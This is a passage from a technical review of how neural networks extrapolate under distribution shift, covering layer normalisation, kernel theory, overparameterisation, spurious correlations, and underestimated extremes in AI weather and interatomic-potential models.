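| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first hidden layer only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second hidden layer only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without normalisation made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins. All the networks' errors tended to increase with surface area, most steeply for the network without normalisation. The normalised networks had an R² above 0, which no constant prediction can have, so they did not simply revert to a constant.

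Bounded outputs can't fully explain the improvement. XGBoost's output is also bounded, because it combines many decision trees that each return one of a limited number of stored values, but it did worst on the larger proteins. Layer normalisation may have helped partly by changing which features the network learned or how it compared inputs.

The second experiment used UTKFace, the portrait collection Kang and colleagues had used to study blur and noise. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict age from faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and tested them on faces labelled "Others". Each network added two fully connected layers to a fixed, pretrained image network. The best version, with layer normalisation before the first of these layers, had an R² of 0.68 on the familiar groups and 0.47 on the new one. The version without normalisation did worst on the new group, although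 all versions were similarly accurate on the familiar groups.

This result is less relevant to the theorem than the protein result. A new group of faces changes the content of the images without making the image vectors unusually long, and pixel values have an upper limit anyway. The experiment suggests that layer normalisation can improve accuracy under a moderate shift, but it hardly tests whether normalisation stops outputs from growing without limit.

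### A kernel that forgets the data

Some kernels measure closeness rather than direction. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts with the same kind of formula, adds a *prior mean* m, the value it predicts before seeing any data:

f(x) = m + Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from every training input, all the exponentials vanish and the prediction returns to m. Under squared error, m equals the OCS if the modeller has set it to the average label. Many modellers leave m at 0, which usually differs from the OCS.

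Hein and colleagues proved a corresponding result for *radial basis function* (RBF) networks, classifiers whose logits are weighted sums of such exponentials. With K classes, every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

A is the largest difference between two classes' weights, summed over the training examples. With ten classes, γ = 1, ε = 0.01 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Raising A to 10,000 increases the distance to only 3.40. The researchers call a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem. Layer normalisation does not provide one, because the kernel it produces levels off as distance grows instead of approaching zero.

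### The shape of the activation function

The activation function determines what an unnormalised network does far from its data. Rocha and colleagues compared three networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, each trained to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. All three fitted the curve almost exactly within that range but departed from it outside.

The ReLU network's output continues in a straight line, so its error keeps growing as the parabola gets steeper. The sigmoid network's output flattens near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other.

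The third network used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in transformers. A GELU unit grows in one direction and approaches zero in the other. Of the network's 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and grew to the right, while the other 30 had negative weights and grew to the left. Far from the data, their combined slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so the output rose on both sides. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

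Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the function they have to learn. Networks with tanh units, which level off at large inputs, could extrapolate a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. A two-layer network whose units square their input could extrapolate a quadratic function, but a four-layer version failed because repeated squaring produces much higher powers.

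Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that a bounded prediction can be very inaccurate. They trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units to reproduce sin(x) between −π and π. Its error there was 0.3% of the average size of the correct answers. Between π and 3π, its output eventually levelled off and the error rose to 155.9%. The OCS for squared error is 0 here, because the positive and negative halves of the wave cancel. Always predicting 0 would have given an error of 100%, so the network did worse than the OCS.

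The same architecture had an error of only 0.3% between π and 3π when it received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x. These inputs repeat every 2π, so the network never received values outside its training range. But the approach works only if the real pattern repeats. Aguilar and colleagues point out that a ninth-degree polynomial is within 1.1% of the sine wave throughout the training range and then moves away from it. Measured against the polynomial, this network's error outside that range was 99.8%.

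### What separates growth from reversion

The results mostly concern different inputs and different networks. The table lists the behaviour expected in each case from theory or experiments.

| Condition | Predicted behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU classifier, almost any input scaled up without limit, no two identical rows in V | Confidence approaches 1 | Hein and colleagues |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, input scaled up | Output approaches a straight line, possibly a flat one | Xu and colleagues |
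| The same network, with a linear target and many training examples in every direction | Predictions approach the correct answers | Xu and colleagues |
| Infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network without layer normalisation | Unlimited outputs for some training sets | Ziomek and colleagues |
| The same network with at least one layer normalisation | Bounded output, not necessarily near the OCS | Ziomek and colleagues |
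| RBF network, input far from all training data | Nearly equal class probabilities | Hein and colleagues |
| Small GELU network with one input and no normalisation | Usually grows in both directions | Rocha and colleagues |
| Small sigmoid network with one input | Levels off, possibly far from the OCS | Rocha and colleagues |
| Deep network with high-dimensional inputs whose content changes | Often moves toward the OCS | Kang and colleagues (experiments) |

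Rocha and colleagues regard reversion to the OCS as a separate regime from the growth they measured. They give three reasons why a network might revert. Softmax probabilities are bounded, normalisation restricts the internal signals, and the output for a distant, high-dimensional input may depend on little but the biases.

The experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that the first two are not essential. Their reward models had unbounded outputs and still moved toward the OCS, and signals also shrank in their networks without normalisation. Softmax does not guarantee reversion either. Its probabilities are bounded, but one can approach 1, which is the farthest a prediction can be from the OCS when the classes are equally common. That leaves the high dimension of the inputs and the way they become unfamiliar.

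The NTK formula can produce both growth and reversion in a single network. Take an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and scale the kernel so that an input of length 1 has a similarity of 1 with itself. Two perpendicular inputs of length 1 then have a similarity of b = 1/(2π), or about 0.16. It is above zero because some hidden units respond to both inputs, and ReLU outputs are never negative. If N training inputs of length 1 are all perpendicular to one another, and a new input of length 1 is perpendicular to all of them, the prediction is

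f(x) = ȳ · Nb / (1 − b + Nb)

where ȳ is the average label. With 1,000 training examples, this is 0.995ȳ, almost exactly the OCS for squared error. But if the new input is three times as long, every similarity triples and the prediction becomes 2.98ȳ. Changing an input's direction brings this network to its default, and making the input longer takes it away again.

Ziomek and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the findings of Kang and colleagues. They argue that in very high dimensions, the kernel is nearly constant for inputs of moderate length, and most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular. Random vectors do tend to be nearly perpendicular, but photographs have more in common, so the calculation illustrates how reversion could arise but doesn't establish that it arises this way in image networks.

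The upper limit on pixel values also keeps images from moving far along a ray. Many other kinds of data have no such limit. A protein's surface area or a company's revenue can be many times larger than anything in the training data. If one measurement becomes very large while the others stay the same, the input's direction approaches that measurement's axis and its length keeps growing. For a network without layer normalisation, this is much like the situation in the proofs about rays.

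## Does having more parameters than data help or hurt accuracy under a shift?

An output can be right or wrong whether or not it has shrunk. Accuracy depends on what the network has learned, and an overparameterised network could have learned almost anything. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) cites the result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can exactly fit any labels, including random ones, on n training inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, that comes to 103,072 parameters.

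Extra parameters reduce the error on shifted inputs in some theoretical models and increase it in others.

### Missed directions and fitted noise

Suppose the correct answer for an input x is β·x, and each training label adds random noise with variance σ² to it. A linear model fits these noisy labels exactly with the smallest possible weights. Its expected squared error on a new input x is then

error(x) = (β_rest·x)² + σ² · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x

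Here β_rest is the part of β at right angles to every training input. The rows of X are the training inputs, and (XᵀX)⁺ is the inverse of XᵀX within the directions they span. The first term is the squared *bias*, where bias means the part of the correct answer that depends on directions missing from the training data. The second term, the *variance*, comes from noise that the model has fitted and the new input amplifies.

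Take the training inputs (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), with β = (1, 1, 1) and σ² = 0.01.

| New input | Correct answer | Average prediction | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The first three inputs have the same length, but their errors differ greatly. The second points in a direction along which the training data varied little, so it magnifies the noise in the fitted weight. The third produces the vanishing output described in earlier sections, and the model is consistently wrong about it. The last row shows that a shift can also lower the error.

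The same split applies to infinitely wide networks described by the neural tangent kernel Θ. Their variance is σ²‖Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x)‖², where the kernel replaces the dot products between inputs.

### Hard shifts and easy shifts

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, worked out which covariate shifts raise the error. They begin with ordinary linear regression, where the N training examples outnumber the d input numbers. The training data then cover every direction, so only the variance remains. For normally distributed inputs, the average error is

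σ² · d/(N − d − 1) · average of rᵢ/λᵢ

where λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along direction i and rᵢ is that of the test inputs.

Suppose a third of the directions have a variance of 2 in training and the rest have a variance of 0.5. If the test variances are instead 1/3 and 4/3, the average ratio of test to training variance rises from 1 to 1.83, so the error rises by 83%. If they are 8/3 and 1/6, the error falls by a third. The total variance is the same in all three cases. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the first shift *hard*, because it moves variation toward directions that were weak in training, and the second *easy*.

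The paper then analyses *random feature* models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the output weights. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear target whose coefficients are random, with no preferred direction. It also assumes that the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow in proportion to one another.

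Extra units help in this setting. Once there are more units than training examples and the model fits the data exactly, adding units never increases the variance, the bias, or the gap between the errors on a hard shift and on familiar data. The results for the bias and the gap require conditions on how the activation function responds to changes in the inputs' overall scale, but ReLU networks meet them automatically. Simulations with 512 numbers per input closely matched the formulas.

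A harder shift leaves a larger error even in a model with infinitely many units and the best possible regularisation, which here means a penalty on large weights. At infinite width, the best penalty is the same for every shift that keeps the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, so an engineer could choose it using familiar data alone. In smaller models, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the best penalty for a hard shift could be much stronger than the best one for familiar data. When they tuned the penalty on familiar data, the error under a hard shift no longer fell steadily as they added units.

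### How a network can memorise noise harmlessly

A model can fit noise exactly and still predict well, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. A toy problem with 100 training examples shows how. Each input has one useful feature, equal to +1 or −1, and the correct answer is a fixed multiple of it. Each input also has many weak features that are unrelated to the answer and whose squares add up to 1. Suppose the vectors of weak features for any two training inputs are at right angles.

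The smallest-weight fit gets the useful feature's weight right to within about 1% on average and uses the weak features to fit the noise. A new input's weak features point in a random direction, so the memorised noise has little effect on the prediction. The table gives the variance on new inputs as a percentage of the noise variance σ².

| Shift | 1,000 weak features | 100,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|
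| None | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| Weak features become five times as large | 248% | 3.5% |
| Square of the useful feature doubles, squares of the weak ones halve | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Memorisation that was harmless can cause serious errors when a shift enlarges the weak features. It becomes nearly harmless again if the same total strength is spread over more features.

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this effect in random feature models with ReLU units. Their inputs have p dimensions, most of them weak, and their networks have at least p hidden units. The shift adds a random vector to each input, independent of the input itself and of the noise. They prove that as the training set grows, the excess error on familiar inputs approaches zero while the excess error under the worst allowed shift stays above

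C · σ²τ · (p/m + s)

Here m is the number of hidden units, τ measures the strength of the shift, s is the share of the inputs' variance that lies in weak directions, and C is a constant. Widening the network reduces p/m but doesn't change s.

They also prove an upper bound that falls with p/m. The two bounds don't prove that widening a particular network lowers its error, because their constants differ and the upper bound contains other terms that stay the same as the network widens. The result for ensembles, which average the outputs of several independently initialised networks, is more conclusive. It guarantees a reduction in error proportional to (1 − 1/K) for K networks, so ten networks give 90% of the reduction guaranteed for an unlimited number. The guaranteed reduction shrinks as the individual networks get wider.

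The theorem applies only when the number of training examples is at most the fourth root of the number of input dimensions, p, so even 1,000 examples would require inputs with a trillion dimensions. Hao and colleagues ran simulations with 40 training examples and 40 input dimensions, where the theorem would have required 2.56 million dimensions. Wider networks and ensembles still had lower errors on shifted inputs, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond the theorem's conditions. However, the label noise in these simulations had a standard deviation of only 0.005, so something other than fitted label noise probably caused much of the error.

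The independence of the shift is essential. In the toy example, the memorised noise forms a weight vector about 10σ long, however many weak features there are. With 100,000 weak features, adding a vector of length 1 in a random direction to the input typically changes the output by only 0.03σ. An attacker who adds a vector of the same length along the memorised noise changes it by 10σ. Hao and colleagues distinguish natural shifts from adversarial ones in this way, and cite earlier work in which benign overfitting made models extremely sensitive to attack. To check their assumptions about natural shifts, they compared photographs with drawings and other styles in the DomainNet collection and found large changes in the variances of image features. They did not test independence, and the changes that turn a photograph into a sketch presumably depend on what the photograph shows.

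The same shift can also help one model and hurt a larger one. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls such shifts beneficial and malignant, and reports that a shift can change from one type to the other between mild and severe overparameterisation. The last row of the table has the same pattern. With 1,000 weak features, most of the error comes from memorised noise, so halving the squares of the weak features reduces the total error from 10.9% to 6.9%. With 100,000, most of the error comes from the weight of the useful feature instead, and the same shift raises the total from 1.1% to 2.0%. The larger model is still more accurate with or without the shift.

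Extra parameters provide no information about the correct answer where there are no data, but knowledge about the target function sometimes does. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove that suitable networks can learn extremely smooth functions of many variables, including some that arise in physics and engineering. The error falls toward zero as the training data increase, even on test inputs entirely outside the training range. The result requires the function to depend less sharply on a variable the further that variable extends beyond the training range. The proof uses networks designed to imitate polynomials, so it doesn't show that an ordinary network would extrapolate as well.

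### When extra parameters strengthen a shortcut

A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of photographs of famous people. Most of the blond people in its training data are women, and most of the men have dark hair. Networks trained to recognise blond hair learn to rely on sex and tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

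Several studies suggest that larger models can be more prone to losing accuracy under a shift. Hao and colleagues cite work by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020) and by Yoav Wald and colleagues (2022) as evidence against their own conclusion.

A second toy example shows how having more parameters can hurt accuracy under a shift. There are 100 training examples with labels of +1 or −1, and the sign of the model's output is its predicted class. One feature, the reliable one, is always 0.1 times the label. Another, the shortcut, equals the label in 90 examples and has the opposite sign in the other 10. The reliable feature is enough to fit every example, but it is so small that the model needs a weight of 10 to output +1 or −1 from it alone.

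Adding weak features unrelated to the label lets the model use the shortcut for most of the data and memorise the exceptions, which takes less total weight. Each weak feature has a squared size of 0.0001, and the weak parts of different training examples are again at right angles to each other. The table shows the average output of the smallest-weight solution on new examples with the label +1. All three models fit the training data exactly.

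| Weak features | Output when the shortcut is right | Output when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | −0.31 |

The largest model misclassifies new examples where the shortcut fails, so its accuracy is about 90% on test data with the original mix and drops to about 50% when the shortcut is right only half the time. The smaller models still classify nearly everything correctly after that change.

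The smallest-weight solution gives the shortcut some weight as soon as there are any weak features to memorise the exceptions with. Wald and colleagues similarly argue that interpolation can prevent *invariance*, meaning a rule that works the same way across environments. Balancing the training data solves the problem in the toy example. If the shortcut is right in 50 examples and wrong in 50, the solution ignores it however many weak features there are. With 10,000 weak features, the average output on new examples labelled +1 is then 0.5, which is half the size of the training label but has the correct sign, whether or not the shortcut is right.

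This example is also a covariate shift, because the correct label for a given input never changes. It differs from the shifts in the favourable theorems because a strong feature, the shortcut, indicates the correct label in most of the training data but stops doing so after the shift. Hao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the shift is independent of the input. Tripuraneni and colleagues average over targets that point in random directions, whereas the target here depends entirely on a weak feature that the shortcut usually accompanies.

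Whether extra parameters help or hurt also depends on the total strength of the features they add, not just on their number. In the benign example, this total stayed the same as the number of features grew, which diluted the memorised noise. In the shortcut example, each new feature increased the total, which made exceptions easier to memorise.

### What happens in trained networks

For many shifts, networks that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for CIFAR-10 and found that each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set tended to come with 1.7 points on the new one, so the gap between the two narrowed as accuracy rose. Later studies, including one by John Miller and colleagues (2021), found similar straight-line relationships in other settings. Researchers often call this pattern *accuracy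 on the line*.

Random feature models produce such a line exactly. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, as the number of hidden units changes in the overparameterised regime,

error under the shift = E₀ + slope × error on familiar data

where E₀ and the slope don't depend on the number of units. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. They compared this with earlier results for ImageNet classifiers. The slope was above 1 for greyscale-corrupted images and below 1 for images on which human annotators strongly agreed.

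This match is suggestive, but the theorem is about squared error in models that differ only in width, while the comparison used the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers that differed in many other ways. The theorem's line also disappears when a model has fewer hidden units than training examples.

For a broader but less direct test, Yu and colleagues assembled 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets to see whether ten methods could predict the models' accuracy ranking on each dataset without using its labels. One method uses *agreement on the line*, a related pattern in how often pairs of models give the same answer. The table shows the rank correlation between this method's predictions and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

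| Test data | What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.93 |
| DomainNet | Artistic styles | 0.43 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Only X-rays of ill women | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from other hospitals | −0.64 |

In the last two rows, the models that the method ranked higher tended to be worse. This could happen if models rely on the same shortcut, because they would then agree with one another while making the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues suggest that the prediction methods fail on datasets such as CelebA and CheXpert partly because models are overconfident on certain groups. They also tested single categories of PACS, a collection of images in four styles. These test sets are just as narrow but have no strong spurious correlation,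 and the method's rank correlations on them were between 0.68 and 0.92. Spurious correlations therefore seem to matter more than the narrowness of the test group.

These results show that a pattern that holds almost perfectly for corrupted photographs can break down in medical images. They don't test accuracy on the line directly. The method infers accuracy from agreement, so it could fail even if the models' accuracies followed a straight line.

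Most of the theory about extra parameters deals with wider networks, and extra depth may have different effects. Wojciech Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) and Md Yousuf Harun and colleagues (2024) have studied a *tunnel effect*, in which deep layers compress features and harm OOD accuracy. A network trained to tell horses from cars could merge all horses into nearly the same representation without losing training accuracy. Its last layers might then be useless for telling horses from zebras, even if earlier layers still recorded the stripes. Such compression could explain why earlier layers did better in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, and measuring only feature norms could miss it.

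### Which solution does training select?

Levine describes *singular learning theory*, a theory of how learning might settle on one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well, such as an intended rule and a shortcut. It deals with Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible parameter settings instead of picking one. As the data increase, this probability concentrates around the exact fits surrounded by the largest number of nearly equivalent settings.

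Two simple losses show how much the region of low-loss parameter settings can differ in size between solutions. Let the parameters a and b each range from −1 to 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is a²b², they cover an area of about 0.22, some 700 times as large, because the loss stays low whenever either parameter is close to zero. Levine stresses two gaps in applying this idea to neural networks. Nobody has established that gradient descent selects solutions in the same way, and the theory does not imply that the favoured solution is the intended rule rather than a shortcut.

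Levine proposes a test case based on a video game in which the coin always appeared at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to move right instead of going to the coin, which became clear only when the coin appeared elsewhere. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and makes the coin's position random in a fraction ε of training episodes. He then asks how likely a two-layer network is to follow the rule "move right" when it disagrees with the rule "go to the coin".

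For linear models, Levine states that the outcome depends on how the input represents the game, not on the starting weights. Suppose a positive output means "move right", and the input is (a, b) when the coin is on the right and (a, −b) when it is on the left, with a and b positive. If the coin is always on the right in training, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class version of cross-entropy) can only change the weights along (a, b). The weights keep growing in that direction, so the starting weights eventually become negligible. When the coin is on the left, the output then has the same sign as a² − b², so the model moves right, away from the coin, if a = 2 and b = 1, but left, towards the coin, if a = 1 and b = 2.

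In this linear model, training on some episodes with the coin on the left would eventually force the weights to follow the coin. A more flexible network might instead memorise those episodes, as the largest model did in the shortcut example. Vardi and colleagues found that the starting weights can also determine which solution a small ReLU network approaches. Levine lists the problem as open for every network of finite width, even one with two hidden units trained with the coin always in the same place.

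## Do weather and materials models also underestimate what they have not seen?

A regression model whose predictions drift toward the optimal constant solution (OCS), the average training label under squared error, will underestimate extremes.

Researchers have found that weather and materials models also underestimate what they have not seen, but reversion to the OCS is only one possible cause. A model might be unable to predict values above the largest in its training data. Squared-error loss also trains a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than the worst one. Or the training data might contain so few extreme cases that the model learns a distorted relation between input and output.

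### Cyclones missing from the training data

AI weather models predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether such a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet, which forecasts in six-hour steps, on the ERA5 reconstruction of weather from 1979 to 2015.

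The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. For one version of the model, the researchers removed every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which roughly excludes cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for a control version they instead removed a random quarter made up of snapshots without such storms. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms of just one ocean basin each. A fifth version used all the data. They trained each version from five random starts, for a total of 25 models.

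The test set contained 20 storms from 2018–2023 that fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms barely got below 980 hPa, so its minimum pressure was typically too high by about 10 hPa or more. When the researchers started it from a storm that was already below 988 hPa, it predicted that the storm would weaken. But it forecast storm tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather about as well as the other versions.

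Smoothing can't explain the difference between these versions, because they shared the same architecture and training procedure. The forecasts also didn't return to the average. Typical tropical pressure is around 1,010 hPa, so a forecast of 980 hPa for a storm of 970 hPa keeps three quarters of the storm's departure from normal. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again.

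This looks like a limit on storm strength rather than on the values the model can output, because the reduced training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues suggest that these storms didn't help because they work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts.

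Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Versions trained without one basin's strong storms predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the full version. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) similarly reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. The paper says this was likely because the training data included similar events elsewhere.

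The way Sun and colleagues removed the storms may have exaggerated the failure. They also had to remove the two snapshots before each snapshot below 988 hPa. So any tropical storm left in the data at 990 hPa stayed at or above 988 hPa for the next 12 hours. Suppose half of all storms at 990 hPa deepen by 6 hPa in the next step and the other half weaken by 6 hPa. The average change is zero, but all the storms left in the training data weaken. A model that learned this data perfectly would predict that storms stop deepening near the threshold.

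The removal changed the relation between the input and the correct answer, so this is not a covariate shift. A cleaner experiment would remove only the training steps that start below 988 hPa and keep those that cross the threshold. A real unprecedented storm poses a milder version of the same problem, since few storms in the historical record come close to the maximum.

### Record heat, cold and wind

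Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared existing AI weather models with a physics model on events that broke local records, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025). The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and the physics model was HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An event counted as a record if it was more extreme than every value for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

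GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES was better than all three AI models on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

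A forecast's shortfall can grow linearly with the size of the event even if nothing caps the forecast. Suppose a temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 9 and an independent, unpredictable part with a variance of 1, both Gaussian. The best forecast under squared error is the predictable part. On days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, this forecast averages 9 degrees above normal, and on days 15 degrees above, it averages 13.5. The shortfall therefore grows from 1 degree to 1.5. Days forecast to be 9 degrees above normal still average 9 degrees above normal.

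Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object to the comparison with HRES on similar grounds. The AI models predict an average, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. Averages are less extreme than single outcomes, which helps explain why the AI models forecast too few records. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) also reports that many AI models miss peak heat 10–15 days ahead because their forecasts are too smooth.

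But smoothing doesn't explain why HRES was closer to the records that occurred. In the example above, a single simulation would be the predictable part plus its own random part. On days that turned out 10 degrees above normal, it would also average 9 degrees above normal, with more scatter. HRES's advantage must come from something else, such as finer resolution, better information or a warm bias.

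Another check by Zhang and colleagues suggests that smoothing isn't the whole explanation. They selected cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. If GraphCast had predicted the true average given the starting conditions, no forecast based on the same conditions could have had a lower squared error on cases chosen this way. GraphCast also can't have a hard cap at the local record, since its forecasts exceeded the record in every selected case.

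Missing data cannot fully explain GraphCast's errors. The operational version was trained further on data from 2016–2021, which included the test year, 2020, but HRES still beat it on that year's record-breaking weather. A model can evidently do badly even on rare events it has seen.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. All three produce a range of possible outcomes instead of an average. In the physics ensemble, 39–45% of heat records were above every forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. For forecasts made three days ahead, the observed number of records was 97% of the number implied by WeatherNext 2's probabilities and 148% of the number implied by the physics ensemble's.

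These results are hard to reconcile with a general ceiling on forecasts at the local record, but they cover only one year and one variable. When the researchers used ERA5 as the reference, the AI models lost most of their advantage and did worse on some measures. The AI models again did better when weather stations were the reference, but both the AI models and the physics ensemble missed at least half of the station records. Records were defined relative to 1979–2017, so a model trained on later years could already have seen some of the temperatures. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

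AI weather models can underestimate cyclone winds even when they don't predict an average. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI model FGN located storms better than the physics ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times. Averaging across simulations can't have lowered these peaks, because the researchers took the strongest wind in each simulated storm before averaging. One possible cause is the training labels, which come from ERA5. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, so even a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would too.

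### Materials that seem too soft

An *interatomic potential* calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers train neural networks to do this because the usual reference method, density functional theory (DFT), is slow. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, three networks intended for materials across the periodic table.

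All three tended to underestimate the energies of surfaces and defects, as well as the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal. The average error for these barriers was between 0.30 and 0.49 electronvolts (eV), depending on the network. The rate of crossing depends exponentially on the barrier, so underestimating a barrier by 0.30 eV makes the predicted rate at room temperature about 100,000 times too high.

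To measure the effect more broadly, Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin and selected ten distorted structures of each. For each compound, they plotted the networks' forces against the DFT forces and fitted a line. A slope below 1 indicates a systematic underestimate, and more than 90% of the compounds had such a slope with all three networks. The researchers call this *softening* because weaker restoring forces make a material behave as if softer springs joined its atoms.

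They attribute the softening to the training data, which came mostly from calculations that move atoms toward a stable arrangement. Forces are small near such arrangements, so the data included few of the steep changes in energy found farther away. Consistent with this explanation, Google DeepMind's GNoME network showed less softening after training on an expanded set of 89 million structures, although some remained. Model size may matter too, because MACE-MP-0, which has about 11 times as many parameters as CHGNet, showed less softening with the same training data.

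The networks also underestimated the vibration frequencies of more than 90% of 229 materials. These frequencies depend on the small forces that act when atoms move slightly from their resting positions. A ceiling at the largest training force would affect only large forces, so it doesn't fit these results.

Reversion to the OCS is harder to rule out. The forces on all the atoms in a crystal add up to zero, so the average force is zero and any underestimate moves the prediction toward the OCS. Outputs that shrank without reverting to the OCS would look the same. The underestimate is usually modest. On distorted structures of one lithium compound, CHGNet's slope was 0.859, so it predicted about 86% of the force.

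Squared-error training can also produce a slope below 1, as in the temperature example, but multiplying those predictions by a number above 1 would increase the squared error. For the lithium compound, Deng and colleagues added a single multiplier to CHGNet and fitted it to one distorted structure. The slope rose to 0.965, which implies a multiplier of about 1.12. The mean absolute error on other structures fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström, which shows that CHGNet's forces were too small and that uncertainty alone did not cause the low slope.

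But most of the error remained. Fine-tuning all the parameters on ten structures reduced it further, to 0.125. These structures came from the same compound as the test structures, so training on that compound, as well as on larger forces, could explain the improvement.

Softening can also distort the data that researchers collect to correct it. At a given temperature, the average squared displacement of an atom on a spring is inversely proportional to the spring's stiffness. If a network makes the spring 14% too soft, its simulations overestimate this average by about 16%. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this problem in liquids. It compares fine-tuning on structures from the original network's simulations with an iterative method in which each fine-tuned network generates structures for the next round.

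### How to tell reversion from a ceiling

A single underestimate doesn't show whether a model's predictions are reverting to the average training label or hitting a ceiling near the largest one. Suppose the training labels average 4 and go up to 10, and a model predicts 8 for an unfamiliar case whose correct value is 15. Either explanation would fit. Testing the model on increasingly unfamiliar cases would help tell them apart, because reversion should eventually bring the predictions down toward 4, while a ceiling should keep them near 10.

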